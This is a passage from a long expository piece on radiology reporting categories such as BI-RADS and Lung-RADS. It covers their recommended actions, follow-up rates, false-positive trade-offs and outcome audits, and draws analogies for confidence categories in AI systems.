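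The improvement coincided with the new rules, but Geller and colleagues had no group of US facilities exempt from them, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of training, new software or growing familiarity with BI-RADS. The rules also can't fully explain the improvement, because they require every report to include an assessment category but don't link the category to a recommendation, which the American College of Radiology does.

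Some mismatches persisted in a later study of 196 radiologists, described in Health Imaging's *AJR*, which used data from 2001 to 2006. Compliance was still increasing, but the chance that a probably benign assessment came with short-interval follow-up depended on characteristics of both the patient and the radiologist. A simple count of matches doesn't separate these two sources of variation. Differences between patients may reflect good judgement, such as recommending biopsy for someone at unusually high risk, but differences between radiologists are harder to defend because a patient can't know which kind of radiologist she has.

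### Separating the category from the action

In 2013 the American College of Radiology stopped requiring the recommended action to match the category. The preface to that year's edition gives the example of a radiologist who biopsies a small group of category 3 calcifications because the patient or her doctor insists. In such cases, the College now lets the radiologist report category 3 without recommending follow-up. It still expects the usual pairing to be right in most cases, so the paired action became a default.

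Uncoupling, as radiologists call this change, also helps when the reason for an action lies outside the image. The American College of Radiology's *Breast MRI FAQ* gives the example of a woman with a history of cancer whose MRI looks benign but whose mammogram looks suspicious. The radiologist may keep "benign" as the MRI category and recommend a biopsy in a separate sentence. Without uncoupling, the radiologist would have to either omit the biopsy from the MRI report or describe a benign-looking scan as suspicious.

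Patients sometimes prefer an action other than the category's default. In the MRI study that AuntMinnie describes, 17 of the 106 women with probably benign findings chose a biopsy. According to a table by Lee and colleagues, these women already had cancer in the other breast, which may explain why some didn't want to wait. Only one of the 106 findings turned out to be malignant, so the "probably benign" label was accurate for the group, even though its default action didn't suit everyone.

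According to Kaplan and Aydemir, the 2025 edition made the separation of category and recommendation a general principle. The radiologist evaluates each finding, and the most suspicious one determines the overall category. The recommendation can also depend on the patient's circumstances and other specialists' opinions, so two patients with the same category can receive different recommendations.

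This flexibility can make reports ambiguous. If a report pairs category 3 with a biopsy and doesn't give the reason, the reader can't tell whether the patient asked for the biopsy or the radiologist made a mistake. Some approved wording also ties the category to an action. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) lists "Probably Benign — Short Interval Follow-up Suggested" among the phrases that the FDA accepts for category 3. A radiologist who used that phrase and then recommended a biopsy would contradict the label.

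### Whether doctors and patients follow the recommendation

A recommendation to wait requires several actions over a long period. Under the usual schedule, a woman in category 3 returns at 6, 12 and 24 months. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which 83.3% of patients attended at 6 months, 75.9% at 12 months and 53.9% at 24 months. *Mammographic follow-up of low-suspicion lesions* (1991) also reports a steady decline in attendance, from 88% at four months to 60% at two years and 47% at three years. Lee and colleagues also show the scans of a woman who missed her follow-up for two years. By then the mass had grown, and a biopsy found cancer.

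People follow urgent recommendations more reliably than less urgent ones. A systematic review, *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, describes a study in which 7.2% of women had no further tests after a recommendation for immediate follow-up, compared with 36.8% after one for short-term follow-up. The women told to follow up immediately probably had more worrying findings, so the wording of the recommendation may not explain the difference.

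The review also covers a study that compared reports with a specific recommendation to reports with none. After adjustment for other differences, women whose reports had a recommendation had 3.55 times the odds of follow-up within 60 days. If half the women without a recommendation had follow-up, that would mean 78% of the women with one did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 11.04, so the true effect could be small or very large.

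Outside mammography, radiologists usually write recommendations in their own words, so researchers can compare different wordings. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (White, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) studied 598 recommendations to a primary care practice in Boston. It counted a recommendation as resolved if someone carried it out or the records included a reason for not doing so, for instance that the doctor thought it unnecessary. By that definition, 87.4% were resolved.

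| Feature of the recommendation | Resolved when present | Resolved when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between radiologist and doctor | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| Own field in the report, not buried in the text | 88.6% | 63.6% |
| Conditional wording, such as "could consider" | 81.9% | 89.7% |
| Explicit time frame | 79.6% | 91.6% |

From the counts that White and colleagues give, doctors judged the action unnecessary for 40 of 176 recommendations with conditional wording, such as "could consider" (23%), but only 5 of 417 unconditional ones (1%). Conditional wording may encourage doctors to use their own judgement, or radiologists may use it mainly when the action probably isn't needed. An observational study can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to assign firm or conditional wording at random to similar findings.

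Radiologists tend to name a date when the follow-up is far off, and people forget distant appointments. When the recommended date was a year or more away, 76.1% of recommendations were resolved, compared with 87.4% for earlier dates. This probably explains why recommendations with a time frame were resolved less often, so the lower rate is not a good reason to leave the time frame out.

A smaller study by Kavandi and colleagues, described in Radiology Business, used 255 reports from a single medical centre. About 65% of patients had the recommended imaging. The median wait was 28 days when the radiologist contacted the doctor directly and 70 days otherwise. The median was 82.5 days when the report specified an interval and 21 days when it didn't, probably for the same reason as in the Boston practice. Radiology Business also reports that doctors followed through more often after strong wording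 ("83% of the time") than after weaker wording (17%). Because these percentages add up to 100, they may be each wording's share of the completed follow-ups, not how often doctors followed each one. The study supports strong wording, but the size of the effect is unclear.

Wording seems to matter most when a report describes the action as optional. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* examined reports of chest scans with an unexpected breast finding. Patients had dedicated breast imaging in 18 of 34 cases when radiologists recommended it, and in none of 20 when they described it as optional. Some of the difference may be justified, because the optional group included patients who needed no new scan if older images were available.

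Doctors may also follow a recommendation that other specialists would not have made. *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations* compared radiologists' recommendations for patients with sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, with those of a board of specialists. The radiologists and the board agreed in only 36% of cases, yet the referring doctors carried out 73% of the radiologists' recommendations. The board more often wanted a biopsy or a referral for treatment, while the radiologists more often wanted another scan soon. The study doesn't establish who was right, but it shows that a high rate of follow-through is not evidence of a good recommendation.

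### A certainty scale combined with follow-up tracking

One large academic hospital tried to improve both its radiologists' recommendations for additional imaging and the follow-through on them. In 2017 it began teaching radiologists to write clear recommendations. In 2018 its chest radiologists piloted a tool that let the referring doctor confirm, modify or reject each recommendation, and a dedicated team checked that necessary scans took place. The hospital also showed radiologists how often they recommended additional imaging compared with their colleagues. In 2019 it extended the tool to all divisions and added monthly reports and a scale for stating diagnostic certainty.

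Over the eight-year study, the rate of recommendations for additional imaging fell by 44%. The share of these recommendations that specified the type of scan, the time frame and the reason rose from 5.6% to 42.3%. Neither measure changed significantly at a second hospital in the same health system, which kept its usual practice. At the end of the study, patients had completed or scheduled over 84% of the actionable recommendations at the first hospital and just under 60% at the second.

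The comparison hospital makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, because a trend affecting the whole health system should have appeared at both sites. But the hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the first had an unusually well-staffed quality team. The certainty scale was introduced with the wider tool and the monthly reports, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The follow-up team is a more direct explanation for the higher completion rate. It addressed a common failure in the Boston practice, where 57% of unresolved recommendations had an agreed plan that nobody had ordered or scheduled.

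### Choosing actions for users of an AI system

An AI developer who pairs confidence categories with actions must decide who chooses the actions. In BI-RADS, a professional committee chose them for one disease, with years of follow-up data. A developer who advises users not to check answers in the top category would need similar evidence about what happens to people who follow that advice. A developer can count how often answers in a category are right, but a hospital or law firm that uses the system knows more about the consequences of an error and which checks its staff can make. It may therefore be better for the developer to define each category's probability range and for the organization to choose the action.

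Whoever chooses the action for a category can choose one that serves their own interests. RSNA's *Radiologists Vary in Follow-Up Imaging Recommendations* describes an analysis of 318,366 reports, in which the rate of recommending further imaging varied by a factor of 2.8 to 6.7 among radiologists in the same specialty. The researchers suggest fear of malpractice claims as one possible reason. An AI developer could likewise attach "consult a professional" to almost every answer to limit its own liability, even when a consultation would cost the user more than it is worth.

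Separating the confidence category from the recommended action would protect the category's meaning. Suppose a system labels answers about medicines "very likely correct (80–95%)" and tells users that they needn't check them. If the developer later decides that pregnant users should check, it would be better to keep the category and change the advice: "very likely correct (80–95%); if you are pregnant, ask a pharmacist before taking this." Moving the answers for pregnant users to a lower category would make the stated probabilities wrong, as happened when radiologists raised a lesion to category 4 to justify a biopsy.

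A default will still be wrong for some users, and firm wording could make this worse, since the doctors in Boston rarely rejected unconditional recommendations. But those doctors knew their patients, and they judged 45 recommendations unnecessary and replaced another 28 with a different action. Together, these were almost as many as the 75 recommendations that went unresolved. Someone using a chatbot at home may have no such expert to catch unsuitable advice. The system could partly compensate by stating whom the default is for and letting users choose another action and record why, much as the hospital's tool let doctors modify or reject a recommendation.

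## Whether categories changed recall and false-positive rates

When a committee assigns an action to each category, it also decides how suspicious a finding must look before anyone acts on it. A new reporting scheme can therefore change how many people doctors call back, even if radiologists see the same findings as before. The report format, the threshold for a positive result and the readers' accuracy often change at the same time, so any of them could explain a drop in false positives after a scheme is introduced.

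Sensitivity and the false-positive rate help to distinguish changes in threshold, reader skill and report format. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who get a positive result, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without cancer who get one. Raising the threshold for a positive result lowers both. Better readers can raise sensitivity without causing more false alarms, or cause fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. A new format should change neither statistic unless it also changes how radiologists judge the images.

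### Lung-RADS applied to an old trial

The clearest evidence comes from lung cancer screening. The National Lung Screening Trial offered three yearly low-dose CT scans to current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. Screening cut deaths from lung cancer by about 20%, but roughly a quarter of the scans were false positives. In 2014 the American College of Radiology released Lung-RADS, the lung counterpart of BI-RADS, partly to reduce false positives. People in categories 1 and 2 return for their next yearly scan, while categories 3 and 4 count as positive and lead to an earlier scan or other tests.

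*Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied the new categories to the trial's existing records of 26,455 first scans and 48,671 later ones. The predictive values in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Lung-RADS cuts false positives in CT lung screening* (2015).

| | Trial's own rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, first scan | 26.6% | 12.8% |
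| False-positive rate, later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity, first scan | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity, later scans | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Positive predictive value, first scan | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Positive predictive value, later scans | 3.5% | 11% |

Lung-RADS would have cut false positives by more than half at the first scan and by three quarters at later ones, but it would also have lowered sensitivity. At the first scan, it would have avoided about 3,600 false positives and missed about 25 more of the 292 cancers. For the later scans, the published rates imply about 8,000 fewer false positives and 60 more missed cancers. Lung-RADS would therefore have avoided between 130 and 145 false positives for each additional cancer missed.

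"Missed" here means the scan would have counted as negative, so the person would have waited a year for the next one. Pinsky told AuntMinnie that many of these cancers might grow so slowly that the delay wouldn't matter, but that conclusive answers could take years.

The radiologists who read these scans never used Lung-RADS, so the results come from the change in the rule for calling a nodule positive, not from clearer wording or better reading. The trial counted a nodule as positive if its greatest diameter was at least 4 mm. Lung-RADS averages the length and width and requires an average of at least 6 mm, or 20 mm for hazy, "nonsolid" nodules. A solid nodule 7 mm long and 4 mm wide was positive in the trial but is negative under Lung-RADS, because its average diameter is 5.5 mm.

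At later scans, a nodule seen before must also have grown to count as positive under Lung-RADS. If a 6 mm nodule looks the same a year later, the result changes from positive to negative, whereas it would still have been positive under the trial's criteria. This is why both false positives and sensitivity fell further after the first scan.

### The same trade-off without categories

A higher size limit produces much the same result without any categories. *Projected outcomes using different nodule sizes* (Gierada, Pinsky and colleagues, 2014) varied only the limit in the same trial data. In 64% of positive scans, the largest nodule measured 7 mm or less. Raising the limit from 4 mm to 5 mm would have avoided 15.8% of false positives and missed or delayed 1.0% of cancer diagnoses. Raising it to 8 mm would have avoided 65.8% of false positives and missed or delayed 10.5% of cancer diagnoses.

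The rates that Pinsky and colleagues report imply that, over all three rounds, Lung-RADS would have avoided about 66% of false positives and missed about 13% of the cancers that the trial's rule caught. A plain 8 mm limit would therefore have done about as well. The two studies may have counted cancers slightly differently, so the plain limit's lower miss rate (10.5%, compared with 13%) isn't good evidence that it is better.

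*Performance of ACR Lung-RADS in a Clinical CT Lung Screening Program* (McKee, Regis and colleagues, 2015) reports a complementary test, in which the threshold changes but the report format barely changes. Radiologists at the researchers' Massachusetts hospital already wrote structured reports, with size limits modelled on the trial's. When the researchers re-sorted 2,180 first scans by the Lung-RADS limits, the share of positive results fell from 27.6% to 10.6%. Of the 370 scans that became negative, 319 had counted as positive because of solid or part-solid nodules between 4 and 6 mm.

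Positive predictive value rose from 6.9% to 17.3%, and no cancers were found among the patients whose results changed to negative. But only 152 of those patients had a year of follow-up. Nodules this small had a cancer rate of 0.5% in the trial, so McKee and colleagues expected only 0.8 cancers in the group. At that rate, they had nearly an even chance of finding none, whether or not the new limits were safe.

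### Lung-RADS in ordinary practice

Clinics that use Lung-RADS have false-positive rates close to those in the reanalysis. Regis, Borondy-Kitts and colleagues, in *Outcomes of Positive and Suspicious Findings*, followed the Massachusetts programme through 10,897 scans of 4,301 people. The rate was 12.3% at the first scan and 5.1% at later ones, while Pinsky and colleagues had projected 12.8% and 5.3%. Walter's *Lung cancer screening using Lung-RADS reduces false-positive rate* reports a rate of 10.4% among more than 1,100 patients in the Bronx. The researchers there attributed the low rate mainly to the 6 mm limit.

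Sensitivity looks better in practice than in the reanalysis. It was 90% in the Bronx, and the Massachusetts figures imply about 94%, since only 11 negative scans were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies count missed cancers. In the trial, doctors investigated nodules of 4 or 5 mm, so they often found a cancer within the year, which the reanalysis counts as one Lung-RADS would have missed. In a clinic that uses Lung-RADS, doctors don't investigate the same nodule until the next yearly scan. If they find the cancer then, it counts as detected by the second scan rather than missed by the first.

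Radiologists may also depart from the size rule when a nodule worries them. Pinsky predicted that some would round a suspicious 5 mm nodule up to 6 mm. In a study by Hammer and Byrne, described in Imaging Technology News, none of the nodules that radiologists had placed in category 2 was cancer. Applying the criteria strictly would have moved another 34 nodules down to that category, including 7 of the study's 29 cancers. Lung-RADS has a category, 4X, for nodules with additional suspicious features, and Hammer and Byrne recommend using it even when such a nodule hasn't grown. Error rates measured in a clinic therefore reflect the radiologists' judgement as well as the published cut-points.

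The same categories also produce different error rates in different populations. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) pooled 31 studies with 104,224 participants. In high-risk groups, mostly smokers, radiologists using the first version of Lung-RADS caught 98% of cancers and cleared 87% of people without cancer. In general populations, they caught 84% and cleared 95%.

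The second version, designed to reduce false positives further, correctly cleared 81% of people without cancer, compared with 90% for the first version overall. The 81% figure comes from four studies, one of which included only people who had nodules, so it doesn't show that the revision failed.

Counting false positives can also exaggerate the benefit to patients. Lung-RADS would have avoided two thirds of the trial's false positives, but *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening*, a review, cites an analysis in which it would have prevented only about one in four of the invasive procedures that followed false positives. This is probably because small nodules usually lead to another scan rather than a needle biopsy or an operation.

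### Mammography recall around the federal rules

There seems to be no similar reanalysis of mammograms from before BI-RADS, and the main US trend data begin in 1996, several years after the first edition. *Time trends in radiologists' interpretive performance at screening mammography* (2010) covers screening mammograms from 1996 to 2004 in women aged 40 to 79 who had been screened before. The federal rules requiring a category in every report took effect midway through that period.

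The recall rate rose from 6.7% in 1996 (10,779 of 160,329 mammograms) to 8.6% in 2004 (24,630 of 285,286), according to Fierce Healthcare. Sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 83.8%, and the false-positive rate from 6.4% to 8.3%. The lead author, Laura Ichikawa, told AuntMinnie (2010) that accuracy had improved overall, and the trends persisted after the researchers accounted for the women's risk factors and for differences between radiologists.

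A rough calculation can separate the effect of a lower threshold from that of better accuracy. It assumes that radiologists' levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. If radiologists had kept their 1996 accuracy and only lowered their threshold until 8.3% of women without cancer were false positives, sensitivity would have risen to about 76%. The remaining eight percentage points of the increase would then come from better accuracy.

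Neither change can be credited to BI-RADS, because the study had no group of US facilities that did not use it. The federal rules also covered equipment, staff qualifications and audits of results.

Other influences on recall are large enough to hide an effect of the categories:

- New equipment can shift recall in either direction. When the Australian state of New South Wales replaced film with digital mammography, recall at first screens rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, but at later screens it fell from 51.4 to 48.6, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*.
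- Screening policy matters too. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied nearly three million examinations that radiologists had reported with BI-RADS. With digital mammography, 56.3% of women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of annual screening, but 38.1% would if they came every two years. With tomosynthesis and annual screening, the figure was 49.6%.
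- Programmes choose different recall targets. US rates are around 10–12%, while organized European programmes generally aim for 3–7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.
- Readers differ in their thresholds. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that experience improves overall performance, but suggests that it may affect how readily a radiologist calls a mammogram positive.

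Fear of lawsuits could also raise recall, and feedback from audits could move it either way. A practice can reduce recall without new categories. AuntMinnie's *SBI* describes one that made several changes, including a second look at possible recalls. On ordinary mammograms, its recall rate fell from 12% to 9.1%, while cancer detection rose from 1.9 to 2.2 per 1,000. Accuracy seems to have improved, although the later detection rate is based on only about 19 cancers.

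### Changing only the number of recalls

A laboratory experiment measured the effect of changing the recall threshold while keeping the cases, readers and report format the same. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) asked five experienced radiologists to read 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. In the first session, the radiologists could recall as many women as they liked. In two later sessions, each at least two months after the previous one, they could recall only 30 women and then only 20.

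| Recall allowed | Median sensitivity | Median false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 80% | 19% |
| 15% | 65% | 8% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% |

Under the strictest recall limit, the radiologists raised about 25 fewer false alarms in this set than with unlimited recall and missed 5 more cancers, which is about 5 false alarms avoided per additional missed cancer. In ordinary screening, where about 0.66% of women have cancer, the same changes in the false-positive and missed-cancer rates would avoid about 84 false alarms per additional missed cancer. The test set therefore makes strict limits look worse than they would be in practice. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison and knew that nobody's care depended on their answers.

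AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* describes an analysis of more than five million UK screening episodes, in which more cancers appeared between screens at facilities with lower recall rates. Elizabeth Burnside, who led the study, argued that programmes should consider a minimum recall rate as well as the usual maximum.

### Biopsies under the thyroid and prostate systems

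In *Reducing the Number of Unnecessary Thyroid Nodule Biopsies*, Abou Shaar, Meteb and colleagues (2022) studied an Ontario hospital that adopted the American College of Radiology's TI-RADS for thyroid ultrasound in March 2019. They re-scored cases from before the change and reported that TI-RADS would have avoided 30 of the 57 biopsies performed in 2018, or 52.6%. The study doesn't show an actual fall in biopsies, because it also includes 57 biopsied nodules from the 13 months after adoption.

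The hospital seems to have chosen nodules for biopsy better after the change. Cell samples from 21 nodules were at least indeterminate, meaning a cancer risk above 10%, compared with 8 before. The safety of skipping the 30 biopsies is less certain. Abou Shaar and colleagues describe all 30 nodules as benign, but of the 25 in the two lowest TI-RADS levels, 7 had given no usable sample and 3 were indeterminate.

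As with Lung-RADS, much of the reduction in biopsies comes from size limits. *Comparison of K-TIRADS, EU-TIRADS and ACR-TIRADS Guidelines for Malignancy Risk Determination* applied three versions of the system to the same patients. The American version would have avoided 49.7% of biopsies, the European 39.5% and the Korean 34.2%. The researchers attribute the American version's larger reduction to its higher size limits for low-risk nodules, and warn that this version may also leave more cancers without a biopsy.

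*Diagnostic Performances of the ACR-TIRADS System in Thyroid Nodules Triage*, an Italian study of nearly 500 nodules, shows how much size limits for biopsy can reduce sensitivity. Sensitivity was 58.9% under the American rules. It would have been 95% if doctors had kept the categories but biopsied every nodule at level 3 or above, regardless of size.

Whether avoiding more biopsies justifies missing more cancers depends on how harmful a missed cancer is. In *Diagnostic Performance of ACR TI-RADS and ATA Guidelines*, the American College of Radiology's system selected 89.2% of cancers for biopsy, compared with 98.4% for the American Thyroid Association's guideline. But when the researchers set the action threshold at 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the College's system gave a net reduction of 41 biopsies per 100 patients, compared with 23 for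 the guideline.

PI-RADS, the prostate system, lets doctors choose the category at which they recommend biopsy. *PI-RADSv2.1 combined with PSA density for optimizing prostate biopsy decisions* covers 462 men, 211 of whom had clinically significant cancer. With the same reports, taking biopsies only at category 3 or above would have spared 64 men a biopsy and missed 2 significant cancers. Raising the threshold to category 4 would have spared 188 men a biopsy and missed 6.

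### Reporting the trade-off for an AI system

An AI developer could produce a similar fall in false alarms just by introducing categories with a different cut-point. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. It currently marks 3,000 answers for a person to check, including 450 of the errors. The developer introduces the category "Uncertain: check before use", which covers 1,500 answers, including 400 of the errors.

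Unnecessary checks fall 57%, from 2,550 to 1,100, but 50 more wrong answers reach users without a check, one for every 29 unnecessary checks avoided. That trade may be good for restaurant recommendations but terrible for drug doses, so the developer should publish both numbers. The developer could have made the same trade by keeping percentages and moving the cut-point.

To measure the effect of the threshold, a developer can apply the old and new rules to the same stored outputs, as Pinsky and colleagues did. This requires a record of which answers were right, but no users. To test the format, the developer needs to show categories to some users and percentages to others, with the same answers marked for checking in both groups. If users who see categories catch more errors without making more unnecessary checks, the developer can attribute the improvement to the format.

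A gain in accuracy would show up in both error rates, false positives and missed cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites studies in which AI-assisted reading of mammograms lowered recall while maintaining or improving cancer detection. A stricter threshold alone wouldn't normally produce that combination. If a developer reports only the fall in recall, readers can't tell whether the system has become more accurate or just less likely to flag problems.

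## Checking categories against outcomes and revising them

Researchers could compare the old and new rules for lung nodules because the trial had recorded which participants turned out to have cancer. The BI-RADS audit collects the same kind of data routinely, so that a practice can check its categories against their published ranges. It works as a loop:

1. The radiologist records a category before anyone knows the outcome.
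2. The practice finds out what happened to the patient from a biopsy, later scans or a cancer registry.
3. An analyst divides the number of cancers in each category by the number of findings in it.
4. The radiologists see their own rates next to their colleagues' rates and the published ranges.
5. If a rate is outside its range, the practice retrains its radiologists, or the committee in charge of the vocabulary changes a definition.

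A cancer rate outside a category's expected range doesn't show why it is outside. If 6% of a practice's category 3 findings are cancer, its radiologists may be putting suspicious findings in that category, or the definition may include a feature that indicates cancer more often than the committee believed. The practice may also see unusually high-risk patients.

A small sample can hide an excessive cancer rate. If a practice has 100 category 3 findings with a true cancer rate of 4%, twice the ceiling, it still has nearly a one-in-four chance of seeing two cancers or fewer, which would look acceptable.

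Category 4 is also hard to check, because its range of 2% to 95% fits almost any result. Its subdivisions allow a stricter test. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites one centre where 8.8% of 1,083 findings in category 4A were cancer, within the 2–10% range for 4A. It also cites a study of several centres in which doctors confirmed only 70.9% of 4A findings as benign. If the rest were cancers, the rate was about 29%, nearly three times the 10% upper limit.

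### What US law requires

US law makes part of this loop compulsory for mammography. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *Quality standards* requires every mammography report to include an overall assessment in official words. The radiologist chooses from seven final assessments. Six match BI-RADS categories 1 to 6, and the seventh is for mammograms that confirm the position of a tissue marker after a procedure. If the work-up is incomplete, the radiologist uses one of two "incomplete" statements instead. According to the American College of Radiology, the rules don't require the category number.

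The federal definitions contain no percentages. A "probably benign" finding has "a high probability of being benign", and a "suspicious" one has "a definite probability of being malignant". Only the College sets the cut-points at 2% and 95%. A radiologist whose "probably benign" findings had a cancer rate of 5% would not meet the College's standard but could arguably still satisfy the federal definition.

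The rules also require each facility to follow up its positive mammograms and compare the pathology results with the radiologists' reports. At least once every 12 months, the facility must calculate the positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and recall rate for each radiologist and for the facility as a whole. A designated physician reviews the results and informs the other radiologists. The FDA amended the rules in 2023, partly to make this audit more useful as feedback to radiologists, according to the Federal Register (2023). The changes took effect in September 2024.

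The rules do not require a facility to calculate a cancer rate for each category or to search for cancers it missed. When a facility learns that a former patient has breast cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms, but it may never learn of a cancer that another hospital diagnosed.

### An audit of Dutch screening

A Dutch study, *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, reports the cancer rate in each category for 93,793 women screened in the Amsterdam region between November 2005 and June 2006, as well as the results of a search of the regional cancer registry.

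Radiologists referred 1.7% of the women to a hospital, and the researchers analysed 1,545 referred breasts. The cancer rate was 14.1% in category 0 (114 of 811), 39.1% in category 4 (226 of 578) and 92.9% in category 5 (145 of 156). The registry search found another 253 cancers, diagnosed within two years of a normal screening result. These made up about a third of all the cancers, and the researchers needed them to calculate the programme's sensitivity, which was 66%.

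The rates rise in the expected order. The category 5 rate is slightly below the official 95%, but its confidence interval (88–96%) includes that figure. The comparison is inexact because the radiologists chose categories from screening mammograms alone, while the official ranges for categories 4 and 5 assume a complete work-up. Category 0 also includes findings that radiologists originally put in category 3, which the programme later dropped.

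The audit was more revealing when the researchers compared the region's four screening units.

| Unit | Share of referrals in category 0 | Cancer rate, category 0 | Share of referrals in category 4 | Cancer rate, category 4 | Cancer rate, category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 12.6% | 62.4% | 29.6% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 10.8% | 30.5% | 36.2% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 50.6% | 94.3% |
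| 4 | 71.6% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 59.8% | 90.2% |

Unit 1 put most of its referrals in category 4, while unit 4 put most in category 0. A category 4 patient referred to a hospital would have had a 30% chance of cancer if she came from unit 1 and a 60% chance if she came from unit 4.

An audit limited to the three figures in US law would probably have missed this. Cancer was present in 32% of all referrals from unit 1 and 30% of all referrals from unit 4, and the two units detected similar shares of the cancers in their populations (68% and 66%). The Amsterdam radiologists already received regular feedback on their results, but it hadn't revealed the difference.

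The Dutch programme responded with the training course described earlier and left the definitions unchanged. The researchers also suggested a quicker hospital route for women in category 0, because 53% of them had needed only further imaging and no biopsy.

A category's cancer rate in one country doesn't carry over to another. The Dutch researchers cite a US study in which the cancer rate was 16.7% in category 4 and 68.4% in category 5, both far below the Amsterdam figures. Dutch radiologists refer very few women, so the findings that lead to referral probably look more worrying on average.

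### One category number with different cancer rates

At a Dutch cancer hospital, 32% of the biopsied groups of calcifications in category 3 (47 of 148) were malignant, about 16 times the official ceiling. *Simplifying Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System classification of mammograms*, by Menezes, Winter-Warnars and colleagues, covers 497 groups biopsied there between 2011 and 2013. The malignancy rate was 49% in category 4 and 83% in category 5. The hospital's radiologists used BI-RADS, so a different scale can't explain the high rate in category 3.

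The choice of patients probably explains some of it. About half came from the screening programme, where radiologists had referred them because their calcifications looked worrying. Others had a history of breast cancer or a high risk of it, or wanted a second opinion. Most women whose calcifications had looked harmless at screening never reached the hospital.

The hospital also biopsied every calcification in category 3 instead of following it up, so its radiologists had less reason to reserve the category for the safest findings. Immediate biopsy can also find cancers that follow-up would miss for years. Of the 47 malignant cases, 39 were purely ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Menezes and colleagues cite research in which malignant calcifications stayed unchanged for up to 63 months, so a study with two years of follow-up could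 have counted some of them as benign.

These differences may not explain the whole gap, and the radiologists may also have misjudged some findings. Menezes and colleagues recommend abolishing category 3 for calcifications that appear without a mass or other abnormality. That makes sense for a hospital with a 32% cancer rate, but in a practice whose rate really is below 2%, it would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

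Other countries use the number 3 differently. On the Australian scale, grade 3 means "indeterminate" and can lead to a biopsy. Farshid, Sullivan and colleagues (2011), in *Independent predictors of breast malignancy in screen-detected microcalcifications*, found cancer in 289 of 1,215 biopsied calcifications with this grade and warn that their scale isn't equivalent to BI-RADS.

The UK's five-point scale had no official probabilities, so Tzias, George and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of breast cancer risk based on the UK five-point classification system*, calculated them from an audit of 3,149 mammograms at a London hospital. Their results rest on only 78 cancers. The table compares them with the follow-up rates for BI-RADS category 3 given earlier, which come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and Saleh and colleagues.

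| Meaning of "3" | Cases | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS: probably benign, at most 2% | Large datasets, two years of follow-up | 0.39% |
| BI-RADS: probably benign, at most 2% | Findings after recall from screening, two years of follow-up | 1.86% |
| BI-RADS: probably benign, at most 2% | Biopsied calcifications at a Dutch cancer hospital | 32% |
| Australian scale: indeterminate | Biopsied calcifications from screening | 23.8% |
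| UK scale: no official probability | Mammograms of women at a clinic for breast symptoms | 13.5% |

### How outcome data changed the words for calcifications

Outcome data can also show that a descriptor is too broad. Before 2003, radiologists described many suspicious calcifications as "pleomorphic", meaning varied in shape. Burnside and colleagues write that, according to published data, pleomorphic calcifications were about as likely to be cancer as suspicious calcifications in general, so the word did not separate higher-risk from lower-risk cases. In the 2003 edition, the BI-RADS committee replaced it with two narrower terms, "coarse heterogeneous" and "fine pleomorphic". A later study confirmed that the two groups had different cancer rates. Menezes and colleagues describe a scheme that places coarse heterogeneous calcifications in category 4B and fine pleomorphic ones in 4C.

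The same edition moved "amorphous" calcifications, which are small and hazy, into an intermediate-risk group, separate from the more dangerous types, after a study found that 20% of them were malignant. A 20% risk corresponds to category 4B, but researchers still debate the choice, and *Amorphous breast calcifications* examines whether 4A would be more appropriate.

Some revisions address practical problems with the terms rather than cancer rates. In the 2025 edition, the American College of Radiology dropped "punctate", a term for very small round calcifications, because radiologists can't practically measure calcifications of around half a millimetre individually. It now calls them all "round". The College had removed "lobular" as a shape in 2013 to avoid confusion with "microlobulated" margins, but in 2025 it removed "microlobulated" and brought the shape back as "lobulated".

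Each change makes old and new records harder to compare. If a practice's cancer rate for "round" calcifications rises after 2025, the reason may be that the term now also covers calcifications formerly called "punctate". An analyst therefore needs to know which edition the radiologist used.

### Correcting the use of certainty phrases

Most reports outside breast imaging have no official probability ranges, so an auditor first has to establish what radiologists mean by their words. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. They used a survey of how 142 radiologists understood common phrases, and fitted a curve to the range of probabilities radiologists had in mind for each phrase rather than reducing it to one number. Zewe's *New method assesses and improves the reliability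 of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* reports that the curve for "consistent with" is concentrated between 90% and 100%, while the curve for "may represent" is a broad hump around 50%.

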